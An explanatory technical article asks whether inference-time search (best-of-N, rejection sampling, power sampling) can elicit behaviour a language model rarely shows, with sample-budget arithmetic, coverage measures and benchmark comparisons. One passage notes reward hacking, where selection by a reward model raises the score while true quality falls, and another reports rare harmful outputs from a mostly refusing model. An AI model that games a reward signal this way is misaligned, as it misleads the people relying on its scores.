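# Can search at inference time produce behaviour that a language model does not already show?

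## The question and the terms it needs

Inference-time alignment means improving a language model's outputs when the model is used, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers more often change the weights, by gathering feedback from people or other models and training until the preferred kind of answer becomes common. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes inference-time methods as selecting or steering a model's responses according to a reward signal. In practice, this covers sampling many responses and keeping one, guiding the text while the model generates it, and having the model revise its own draft. A common argument is that these methods can only amplify what the model already does with some probability.

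Suppose a user wants a proof of a lemma in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies each step of a proof. The model produces a valid proof once in a million samples, and the user can draw a thousand. The chance that at least one of them is valid is about 0.1%. A better way of choosing among the samples would not help, because almost certainly none of them is valid. But a user who could draw three million samples would very probably get a valid proof, so it would be odd to call the proof beyond the model's reach. Whether search "can" produce the proof can therefore be answered only for a stated number of samples.

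### What a search draws from

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write in this way:

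p(x₀, …, x_T) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(x_T | x₀, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, including the user's prompt.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. If every token in a 500-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so even an ordinary answer is very unlikely as an exact string. Search can succeed by finding any acceptable response, so let p be the total probability of all acceptable responses.

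This p is specific to one prompt, and a different prompt can give a very different p. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found that solutions in what it calls a "non-causal" frame never appeared in 300 ordinary generations, but all three models it tested produced them when asked outright. Zero in 300 is compatible with an average rate of up to about 1%, so such solutions may only have been uncommon under the ordinary prompts. Either way, anyone who tested only those prompts would have badly underestimated what different wording could bring out.

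### Checking and choosing

A verifier checks a response, or one step of it, and returns pass or fail. Lean's proof checker and a program's unit tests are examples. Some verifiers are more reliable than others. One that checks only the final answer to a maths problem also passes lucky guesses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked the reasoning by hand to see how often that happened. They took the 25 grade-school word problems that a pretrained-only model got right at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, the model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. On a harder competition set, the same was true of five out of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. So guessing inflated the result a little there, though the hand check covered only a few dozen problems.

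Most requests, such as one for a kind letter, have no such checker. For these, developers use a reward model, a learned scorer that estimates how good a response is. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) describes each training example as a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that better fits the rewarded behaviour. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true reward, which is what the user wants and is never available to the search, from the reward model's estimate of it, which can be wrong.

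The simplest search that uses such a score is best-of-N, which samples N responses independently, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. If the scorer is a perfect verifier, this succeeds whenever at least one of the N responses is correct. If the scorer is a reward model, a larger N also creates more chances for a bad response with an inflated score to be selected. This is one route to reward hacking, in which the measured score rises while true quality stalls or falls.

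Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a single problem with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. It does not measure whether the correct sample can be picked out from the others. Yue and colleagues say they use it to probe the limits of a model and not to judge practical usefulness, since a user who cannot recognise the correct sample gains nothing from having it.

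A benchmark's pass@k is an average over problems, as the formula in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) shows, and models with the same average success rate can have different pass@k. For example, two models can both score 10% with one sample. If one always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@64 is still 10%. If the other solves each problem a tenth of the time, its pass@64 is 99.9%.

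*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the measured success rate into the formula consistently underestimates the number. The standard method is instead to draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all failures.

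In self-refinement, the user, or a program acting for the user, gives the model its own output to criticise or revise, once or many times. Unlike the methods above, this adds the draft to the prompt, so the second version comes from a different distribution than the first, with a different p. The one-in-a-million figure for the Lean proof applied to the original prompt, and we can't infer from it how often the model would repair a nearly valid proof included in the prompt.

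### The claim in a strong form and a useful form

The strong form of the claim is that search cannot produce anything to which the model gives zero probability. This is true but rules out almost nothing, because a softmax over finite scores never outputs an exact zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Large Language Monkeys* that any such model solves every problem given unlimited samples. The same is true of a random number generator, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, picking tokens uniformly at random hits one particular 100-token answer only about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ tries.

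The one exception is truncation, which many samplers use. For example, Yue and colleagues sampled with a "top-p" of 0.95, so at each step the sampler kept the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discarded the others. A response that needs a discarded token then has a probability of exactly zero, and drawing more samples cannot produce it. But truncation is a sampler setting, and anyone who controls the sampler can turn it off.

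The strong form is empty, which causes trouble when a definition relies on it. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once under unlimited resampling. Taken literally, and without truncated sampling, that set contains every problem whose answer fits in the output, for every model. The paper measures success within 64 attempts, which is a sensible quantity but different from the one it defines.

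The useful form says that search cannot produce, within a realistic budget, what the model almost never produces. This one has content, and the arithmetic behind it is short. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, then n samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

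because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Success probability per sample | Samples for a 95% chance of one success | Chance of a success in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.00001 | about 300,000 | 1% |
| 0.000001 | about 3,000,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation also works in reverse, which matters when somebody reports that a model "cannot" do something. After n failures and no success, the 95% upper bound on the success probability p is about 3/n. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failed samples, p could still be as high as 0.00037, or about one in 2,700. Here, a behaviour is latent if the model produces it with a small but positive probability. In practice, a claim that a behaviour is latent has to include the number of samples it took to see it.

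Measured ability can depend heavily on the number of samples. Wu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, on a family of dice puzzles. It solved none of them with up to four samples per puzzle, 36% with 256, and all of them with 8,192. An evaluator who stopped at four would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Brown and colleagues found a similar increase for the pretrained-only Gemma-2B on competitive programming problems, from 0.02% solved with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On the same problems, eight models of the Pythia family, also pretrained-only, solved nothing in 10,000 samples each. This shows only that their chance of success on any given problem was probably below about one in 3,000 per sample, though for a user with an ordinary budget that is effectively zero.

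Small sampling budgets support much weaker conclusions than papers sometimes draw from them. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 40 samples of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a post-trained model, brought only marginal gains on rubric scores, and calls this a clear capability ceiling. The result is evidence about what the model can achieve within 40 samples. If a given score never appears in those samples, the model could still reach it in as many as 7% of attempts.

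The number of samples that is realistic depends on the use. Brown and colleagues mention AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming whose results kept improving up to a million samples per problem. A person waiting for a chat reply might tolerate ten. A company with many users draws a large number of samples just by serving them. Over a billion requests, a one-in-a-million behaviour appears about a thousand times, even though any single user is unlikely to see it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study rare outputs that nobody wants. They found many queries with a small but non-zero chance of drawing harmful instructions from a model that refuses most of the time. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

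The 3/p rule assumes independent attempts at the same prompt. A method that checks partial work or adds feedback to the prompt samples from different distributions, so the original p doesn't bound the compute it needs. Most of the interesting exceptions to the useful form come from such methods.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

"Distribution shift" can mean at least three things in this subject, and more sampling helps with only one of them.

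Good responses may be very different from what the model usually writes, as in the Lean case. Theorists discuss this in terms of coverage, meaning how much probability the base model gives to the responses that a better policy would give (a policy is a model viewed as a distribution over responses). Brown and colleagues use "coverage" differently, for the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Good responses that the model rarely writes can be hard to score as well as hard to find, because the reward model may not have been trained on anything like them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that scores can become miscalibrated as responses move away from the reward model's training data.

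Prompts may also differ from those used to train the language model or the reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes shifts in prompts from shifts in responses for reward models. The prompts shift if a developer trains a reward model on everyday chat and applies it to legal questions, while only the responses shift if the developer keeps the chat prompts but scores the output of a newer model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically, splitting coverage into a prompt component and a policy component. The distinction matters in practice because extra samples can make up for good answers being rare, but they do not correct a reward model that misjudges a whole field.

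Repeated refinement also changes the kind of input the model receives. In the first round, the model responds to the user's prompt. In the second, its input is that prompt plus its own draft, and by the tenth it is revising a text that has already passed through it nine times. The request and the weights stay the same, but after enough rounds the inputs may resemble neither what users write nor what the model writes at a first attempt. A success rate measured after one revision is therefore weak evidence about the success rate after the tenth. Plain repeated sampling avoids this problem because every sample comes from the same distribution.

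### Which model is the "base model"?

Claims about what was "already there" nearly always refer to a base model, but papers use that term for different kinds of model. In the maths experiments of Yue and colleagues, it means a model straight from pretraining, which has only learned to predict text. In their coding experiments, it means an instruction-tuned model or one that learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, because they say reinforcement learning on code tends to be unstable when it starts from a purely pretrained model. Karan and Du count Phi-3.5-mini-instruct among their base models, and Zhai and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One table in Wu and colleagues labels both the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as "Base". For Huang and colleagues, the base policy may have had any amount of post-training.

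This is all correct as long as "base model" means only the frozen model from which a search draws its text. But a result for one kind of base model may not hold for another. For example, the model that solved all the dice puzzles with 8,192 samples had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Yue and colleagues find that this kind of distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns. The result therefore shows that the model had the ability after distillation, but not whether the ability came from pretraining.

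Post-training can lower the probability of an output as well as raise it. *Learned but Not Expressed* describes its missing content as consistent with the effects of alignment training, but the quoted results do not isolate the cause. If this interpretation is right, the pretrained version of a model may produce some outputs within a thousand samples that the released version would not produce in a million.

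## Choosing among complete responses

Best-of-N returns one of N complete responses that the base model wrote, so it can only amplify behaviour that the model can already produce.

### The limit on amplification

Take any property a response can have, such as being a valid proof or containing a threat, and let p be the probability that a single response from the base model has it. The proof takes two lines:

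1. The returned response is one of the N samples, so it can have the property only if at least one sample does, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.
2. The chance that at least one of N events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

For N = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the first limit is 63%, while Np is 100%, which rules nothing out. If p is instead 0.000001, the first limit is 0.09995% and Np is 0.1%. The simple bound, Np, matters when success is rare, and in that case it is nearly exact.

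The proof does not depend on how the score works. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove the Np bound for any "selection rule", meaning any way of picking one of the samples. The rule could be a perfect verifier, a bad reward model or a panel of mathematicians. A better rule gets closer to the bound but can't exceed it. The bound also covers majority voting over final answers, because the winning answer is one that the model sampled. It does not cover a program that joins the first half of one proof to the second half of another, because the result may not be among the samples.

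The bound also applies to unwanted outputs. If a model writes dangerous instructions in one response out of a million, best-of-100 returns them at most once in 10,000 uses, even if the reward model scores them highest.

Selection can suppress a common fault with far fewer samples than it needs to make a rare success common. Suppose half of a model's replies to some prompt are rude, and a perfect checker prefers polite ones. Best-of-10 returns a rude reply only if all ten samples are rude, which happens about once in a thousand uses. But if a behaviour appears in only one in a thousand samples, best-of-10 can raise its rate to 1% at most. A user may therefore see a very large improvement from best-of-N even when it has not made any rare behaviour common.

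### How far best-of-N moves the distribution

Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far best-of-N moves the distribution of responses from the model's original one. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

By the Np bound, best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as before. Every log ratio is therefore at most log N, and so is their average. A slightly sharper bound is

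KL(best-of-N ‖ base) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and about 12.8 nats for N = 1,000,000.

To derive the formula, suppose no two responses have the same score, and let u be the fraction of the base model's responses that score no higher than the chosen one. For a single random sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, u has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

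This calculation treats u as continuous, which is reasonable only if each response is very unlikely, but many papers quoted the formula as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better one almost every time, and the divergence approaches log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and keeps growing with N.

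The bound's looseness depends mainly on how likely individual responses are. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. If δ is 10⁻²³, as in the earlier example of a 500-token response, the error at N = 1,000 is negligible. The formula is looser for prompts with short, predictable answers. When the post-trained Gemma 9B IT was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. Tied scores also loosen the bound. If a verifier only passes or fails responses and 10% pass, picking at random among the passing ones gives a divergence that levels off at log 10, or 2.3 nats, as N grows.

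Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as a sign that the base model's other abilities are largely intact. But neither divergence nor another common measure, the win rate, shows whether the search found anything good. The win rate is how often the chosen response beats a fresh sample from the base model. They prove that, for a response chosen from N samples, it is at most N/(N + 1) when the judge uses the same score as the selection. With a thousand samples, it can be as high as 99.9% even when all thousand are invalid proofs.

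### The tilted distribution

KL divergence also appears in training. Developers commonly want a policy that earns a high reward r(y) without moving far from the base model π, so they maximise

(average reward) − β × KL(new policy ‖ π)

where β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π_β(y) = π(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

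Here Z is the sum of π(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This is called the tilted distribution because it shifts the base model's probabilities towards responses with high rewards. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty targets this distribution by changing the weights. Rejection sampling can target it without changing the weights, by drawing responses and keeping each one with a probability that depends on its reward.

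If π(y) is zero, the product is zero whatever the reward, so π_β(y) is also zero. As with the strong form of the claim, this matters little for a softmax that never outputs an exact zero. A finite bound is more informative. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then exp(r(y)/β) is at most exp(R/β) and Z is at least 1, so tilting makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely. This factor limits amplification as N does for best-of-N.

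In the Lean lemma example, a valid proof has a reward of 1, anything else has a reward of 0, and the success rate is one in a million. Valid proofs make up half of the tilted distribution when exp(1/β) is about a million, or β is about 0.072. A rejection sampler for this target keeps every valid proof and keeps each invalid one with a probability of one in a million. About two samples in a million survive, so it takes about 500,000 samples to get one survivor. Half of the survivors are still invalid, so finding a valid proof this way takes about as many samples as a blind search. More generally, Huang and colleagues point out that simulating the tilted distribution with rejection sampling takes on the order of exp(R/β) samples.

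Training aims for the same target by updating the model's weights, and an update made on one prompt can change the probabilities on every other prompt. A trained model also may not reach the target exactly. The formula describes the optimum of the training objective, and only experiments can show what training produces.

Best-of-N does not sample from the tilted distribution either, though it can perform about as well. Beirami and colleagues give an example of a model with three possible outputs, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-N and tilting can produce quite different distributions over these outputs, but their win rates are almost the same at a given KL divergence.

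### Measuring coverage

The success probability p works well when responses are either right or wrong. For an open-ended request there may be no such line, so theorists compare the base model π with some better policy π*. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

C = the average of π*(y)/π(y) over responses y drawn from π*

It equals 1 if the two policies are identical and grows as the base model neglects what the better policy would write. A larger coefficient therefore means worse coverage. Here is a toy case:

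| Response | Probability under the base model | Probability under the better policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.998 |
| B (excellent) | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| All others (poor) | 0.499999 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient is 0.999 × 1.998 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 3. This is low, which is an accurate indication of average quality, since five samples include response A 97% of the time. But even a thousand samples almost certainly won't include response B, which adds only 1 to the coefficient because the better policy rarely writes it either. Search can therefore miss some of the most interesting things the better policy does, even when the coverage coefficient is good.

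Other measures are more sensitive to such cases. Huang and colleagues also use the largest ratio, which is 1,000 here, and prove stronger guarantees for best-of-N when it is small. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines coverage as the chance that a response from the better policy has a ratio of at least M. For M = 100, that chance is 0.001 in the toy case.

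The Np bound therefore limits how closely selection can imitate the better policy. With 100 samples, no selection rule can return B with a probability above 0.0001, while the better policy returns it with probability 0.001, a shortfall of at least 0.0009. Block and Polyanskiy prove more generally that adding up such shortfalls over all responses gives a minimum distance between the output distribution of any selection rule and the target distribution.

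The coefficient also depends heavily on which better policy we choose. For a task with a verifier, a natural choice is the base model restricted to its own correct responses. Every ratio is then 1/p, so the coefficient is also 1/p. For the Lean lemma this is a million, in line with the 3/p rule. But if the chosen policy always writes the same 500-token proof, word for word, the coefficient could be 10²³ even if the base model proves the lemma some other way in half its attempts. A very large coefficient shows that search cannot imitate that particular policy, but search may still solve the problem.

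According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), coverage of high-quality responses is necessary and sufficient for methods such as best-of-N to succeed. The paper also argues that ordinary next-token training improves coverage as a side effect, and that cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining success, can be a poor guide to later performance. If so, pretraining strongly influences what search can find, even if developers never measure coverage directly. But coverage is sufficient only if the scores identify good responses, which a reward model's scores do not always do.

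### What the argument assumes

Huang and colleagues state their results for what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework. For a given prompt, the search designer can draw N complete responses from the base model and see each one's probability and reward-model score. N measures how much computation the search uses. The designer can't look inside the model, stop a response halfway, rewrite the prompt or change the weights. Best-of-N and rejection sampling both fit this framework.

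Sriraman and Block study a version of the problem in which the designer sees the responses' scores but not their probabilities. They find that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, provided the reward model usually ranks pairs of the base model's responses correctly. Under those conditions, a cleverer way of choosing among the same samples would gain little, so a large improvement from the same number of samples requires changing how the model produces them.

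Many methods change the distribution they sample from, for example by checking half-finished proofs or adding the Lean checker's error messages to the prompt. The Np bound still holds for the new distribution, but the p measured on the original prompt no longer limits the result. The proof that search only amplifies what the model already does therefore applies to choosing among complete responses to a fixed prompt, but not to search in general.

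Huang and colleagues suggest "opening the black box" as future work, for example by using the model's learned representations. But a method that uses the model's internals only to decide which finished response to keep is still a selection rule, so the bound still applies.

### Seeking more varied candidates

Independent samples are often near-copies of each other, and checking ten versions of the same wrong idea is wasteful. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text, to choose a more varied set. Their method works as follows:

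1. Sample a large pool of responses, 6,400 per question in most of their tests.
2. For each response, average the final-layer hidden states over all its tokens to get a vector h.
3. Pick one response at random, then repeatedly add the response with the largest value of hᵀΣ⁻¹h.
4. Send the chosen responses to the verifier.

The matrix Σ summarises the vectors chosen so far. The value hᵀΣ⁻¹h is large when h points in a direction that the earlier choices have hardly covered, so the method favours responses that the model represents differently from those already chosen.

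With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model, this roughly halved the number of responses the verifier had to check before finding a correct one on two sets of maths problems, a set of Python tasks and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. On competition maths with the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the method improved verifier efficiency three to six times over random picks from the same pool, measured by pass@k, in four of the five sampling settings tested. It did worse in the fifth, a high-temperature setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, and Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because incoherent responses look novel without being correct. Some weak models, such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, also gained nothing or got worse. Where a verifier checks only the final answer, part of the gain may come from lucky guesses, since a varied set contains more distinct answers.

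These gains reduce the number of verifier calls, but no selection method can find a correct response if the pool of 6,400 contains none. Once k equals the size of the pool, both methods have the same pass@k. Tuyls and colleagues say that the method is no more compute-efficient than ordinary sampling, because it still requires generating the pool.

Saving verifier calls can still be valuable when each check is expensive. In a preliminary test with ESM3-open, a model that generates protein sequences, random picking needed 240 checks on average to find a plausible protein, while the varied selection needed 6.7. The check was a pair of confidence scores from a structure-prediction program, which is an imperfect stand-in for laboratory work. If the result holds up in the laboratory, it would greatly reduce the cost of a project, though all the useful proteins would still have been in the original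 pool.

A second version of the method changes the generation itself. At each step, it raises the scores of tokens that would make the text differ from earlier responses to the same prompt. This does change p, so it could in principle widen what a user can reach with a fixed number of samples. Tuyls and colleagues tried it with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 hard maths problems. It tended to solve fewer problems than ordinary sampling when few samples were drawn, and more once the number passed roughly 512 to 640. The sampler kept only the 128 most probable tokens at each step, so the method only made existing options more likely. The result is promising but weak evidence that the method widens reach, because the test covered one model and one set of problems, and the method used more computation for the same number of samples, with at least one extra pass through the model at each step.

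The same measure of novelty can serve as a bonus during reinforcement learning. On a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus needed 80 samples to solve as many problems as the same model trained without it solved with 256. Its responses to other maths problems were less likely under the original model than those from ordinary training, though the original model might still be able to produce them. Tuyls and colleagues gave the bonus only on problems where at least one attempt in the batch was correct, because giving it when every attempt was wrong hurt performance.

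## Sharpening the model's own probabilities

Sharpening moves probability towards responses that are already likely under the base model, in the hope that these are more often correct. It doesn't use a verifier or a reward model, one of which is usually needed to tell good samples from bad ones. If accuracy improves, the ability very probably came from the base model, because nothing else supplied information about the right answer.

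### Raising whole responses to a power

The power distribution takes the base model's probability for each complete response, raises it to a power α above 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π_α(y) = π(y)^α / Z

Z is the sum of π(y)^α over all possible responses. If one response is ten times as likely as another under the base model, it is 100 times as likely at α = 2 and 10,000 times as likely at α = 4. As α grows, nearly all the probability ends up on the most likely response.

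Sharpening is a special case of the tilted distribution. Since π(y)^α equals π(y) × exp((α − 1) log π(y)), the reward is the model's own log-probability, and α − 1 takes the place of 1/β.

Lowering the temperature sounds like the same operation, but it raises the probability of each next token to a power and rescales at every step. Karan and Du prove that the two methods give different distributions. Suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. A leads to six equally likely endings, so each complete response starting with A has a probability of 0.1. B leads to only one ending, so that response has a probability of 0.4. With α = 2:

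| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 | A 69% of the time |
| Power distribution | 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 | 0.4² = 0.16 | B 73% of the time |

Low temperature squares the probability of the first token without regard to what follows. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete response, then adds up the results for all responses that share a first token. This raises the probability of a first token that leads to one likely response relative to one that leads to many unlikely responses.

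This could help with reasoning, where a good first step often leads to a clear continuation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. The model can guess immediately or start with a plan, which leads to the right answer 95% of the time. The guess is the likelier first token, so low temperature favours it, but the power distribution favours the plan.

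In principle, sharpening can amplify a response much more than best-of-N can. Suppose a model writes one particular proof, word for word, once in a million samples, and the rest of its output consists of about 10²³ different wrong attempts, each with probability about 10⁻²³. At α = 2, the proof has a weight of 10⁻¹², while all the wrong attempts together have a weight of about 10⁻²³. An exact sample from the power distribution would almost certainly be the proof. A low success rate therefore doesn't rule out a large gain from sharpening. But exact sampling is infeasible, because computing Z means adding up a term for every possible response, and an approximate sampler still has to find the proof.

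### Sampling by repeated revision

Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for cases where only relative probabilities are known. Their sampler builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens, with α = 4:

1. Generate the first block from the base model at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it, and generate the rest again.
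3. Accept the new text x′ in place of the current text x with the probability given below, or else keep x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.
5. Add another block and return to step 2, until the model ends its response or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

[π(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [π(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of generating x′ when revising x. The q terms correct for the fact that the generator proposes some texts more often than others. Z would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the sampler never has to compute it.

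In the A and B example, suppose every revision generates a whole new response at ordinary temperature. The ratio for a move from one of the A responses to the B response is (0.4² × 0.1) / (0.1² × 0.4) = 4, so the sampler always accepts it. The ratio for the reverse move is 1/4, so the sampler accepts it a quarter of the time. Over many rounds, the current text is the B response 73% of the time, which matches the power distribution.

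The random position can fall in any earlier block, so the sampler can in principle undo an early decision. Because the sampler also builds on text it has already kept, its candidates are not independent complete responses, and the Np bound does not apply to them.

The algorithm reaches its target given enough steps, but it can need impractically many. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, point out that a cut at a random position rarely falls early enough to change the overall approach. If a 600-token proof commits to induction at token 20, a random cut comes before that choice only about 3% of the time. Their version cuts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, and they report higher accuracy than with random cuts.

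### Accuracy against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du tested two pretrained-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and the maths-focused Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and one post-trained model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They compared power sampling with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran on competition maths problems with known answers. The four benchmarks were:

- MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems
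- HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks with unit tests
- GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions
- AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests, where GPT-4-turbo judges the responses against its own

The table gives the percentage correct from a single response, or the length-adjusted win rate for AlpacaEval.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
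|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
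| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models, without training or an answer key. It beat GRPO on HumanEval for all three models, though GRPO had trained them only on maths. The largest gap there, 59.8 points with Phi, is stronger evidence of a poor training run than of effective sampling, since GRPO left Phi worse at programming than before.

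Much of the improvement over ordinary sampling comes from low temperature, which requires no extra computation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature gives 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained, so the remaining 5.8 points are a fairer measure of what power sampling adds.

Karan and Du also measured pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Power sampling beat GRPO for every k above 1, and it beat the base model until the two curves met at large k. Where they meet, the base model solves about as many problems with ordinary samples, so these results give no sign that power sampling reached problems outside the base model's range. (Researchers dispute what GRPO's weaker pass@k implies about reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.)

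The sampler generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This figure comes from the formula N × T / (4B), with N = 10 revisions per block, an average response length of T = 679 tokens and a block size of B = 192. With the same number of tokens, a user could draw about nine ordinary responses and keep the one with the highest probability under the model, so best-of-N is the natural comparison.

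### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the gains come from selecting likely text rather than from approximating the power distribution. They ran Metropolis–Hastings chains for 400 steps and found that, as α rose, the chains got stuck at high-probability texts and accepted almost only likelier ones. A simple rule that always moves to a likelier text would behave in roughly the same way.

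They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a faster sampler that grows many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. It gives each particle a weight and periodically copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. A few particles can end up with nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this as the number of equally weighted particles that would be about as informative. With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end of generation, the particles had only six distinct openings among them.

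If the samplers mainly keep likely text, a simple best-of-N that ranks responses by likelihood should perform about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried drawing responses at low temperature and returning the one with the highest average log-probability per token. They also tried a version with pruning, which runs 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four likeliest and copies them. These are the MATH500 results, in per cent:

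| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (post-trained) | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-N by likelihood | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N with pruning | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuned towards the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

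For the pretrained-only Qwen model, plain best-of-N achieved 89% of Power-SMC's gain over ordinary sampling, but low-temperature sampling alone achieved most of that gain. Power-SMC scored 7.5 points above low-temperature sampling, compared with 4.1 points for plain best-of-N and 6.9 for the version with pruning. On GPQA, plain best-of-N scored slightly higher than Power-SMC for all three models, while the version with pruning scored lower than low-temperature sampling.

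The table supports the critique of Power-SMC fairly well, but it doesn't include Karan and Du's own sampler. However, Zhou and colleagues found that best-of-N scored lower than their version of Metropolis–Hastings in most settings when given about as many tokens. Simple selection seems to explain much of the benefit, but perhaps not all of it.

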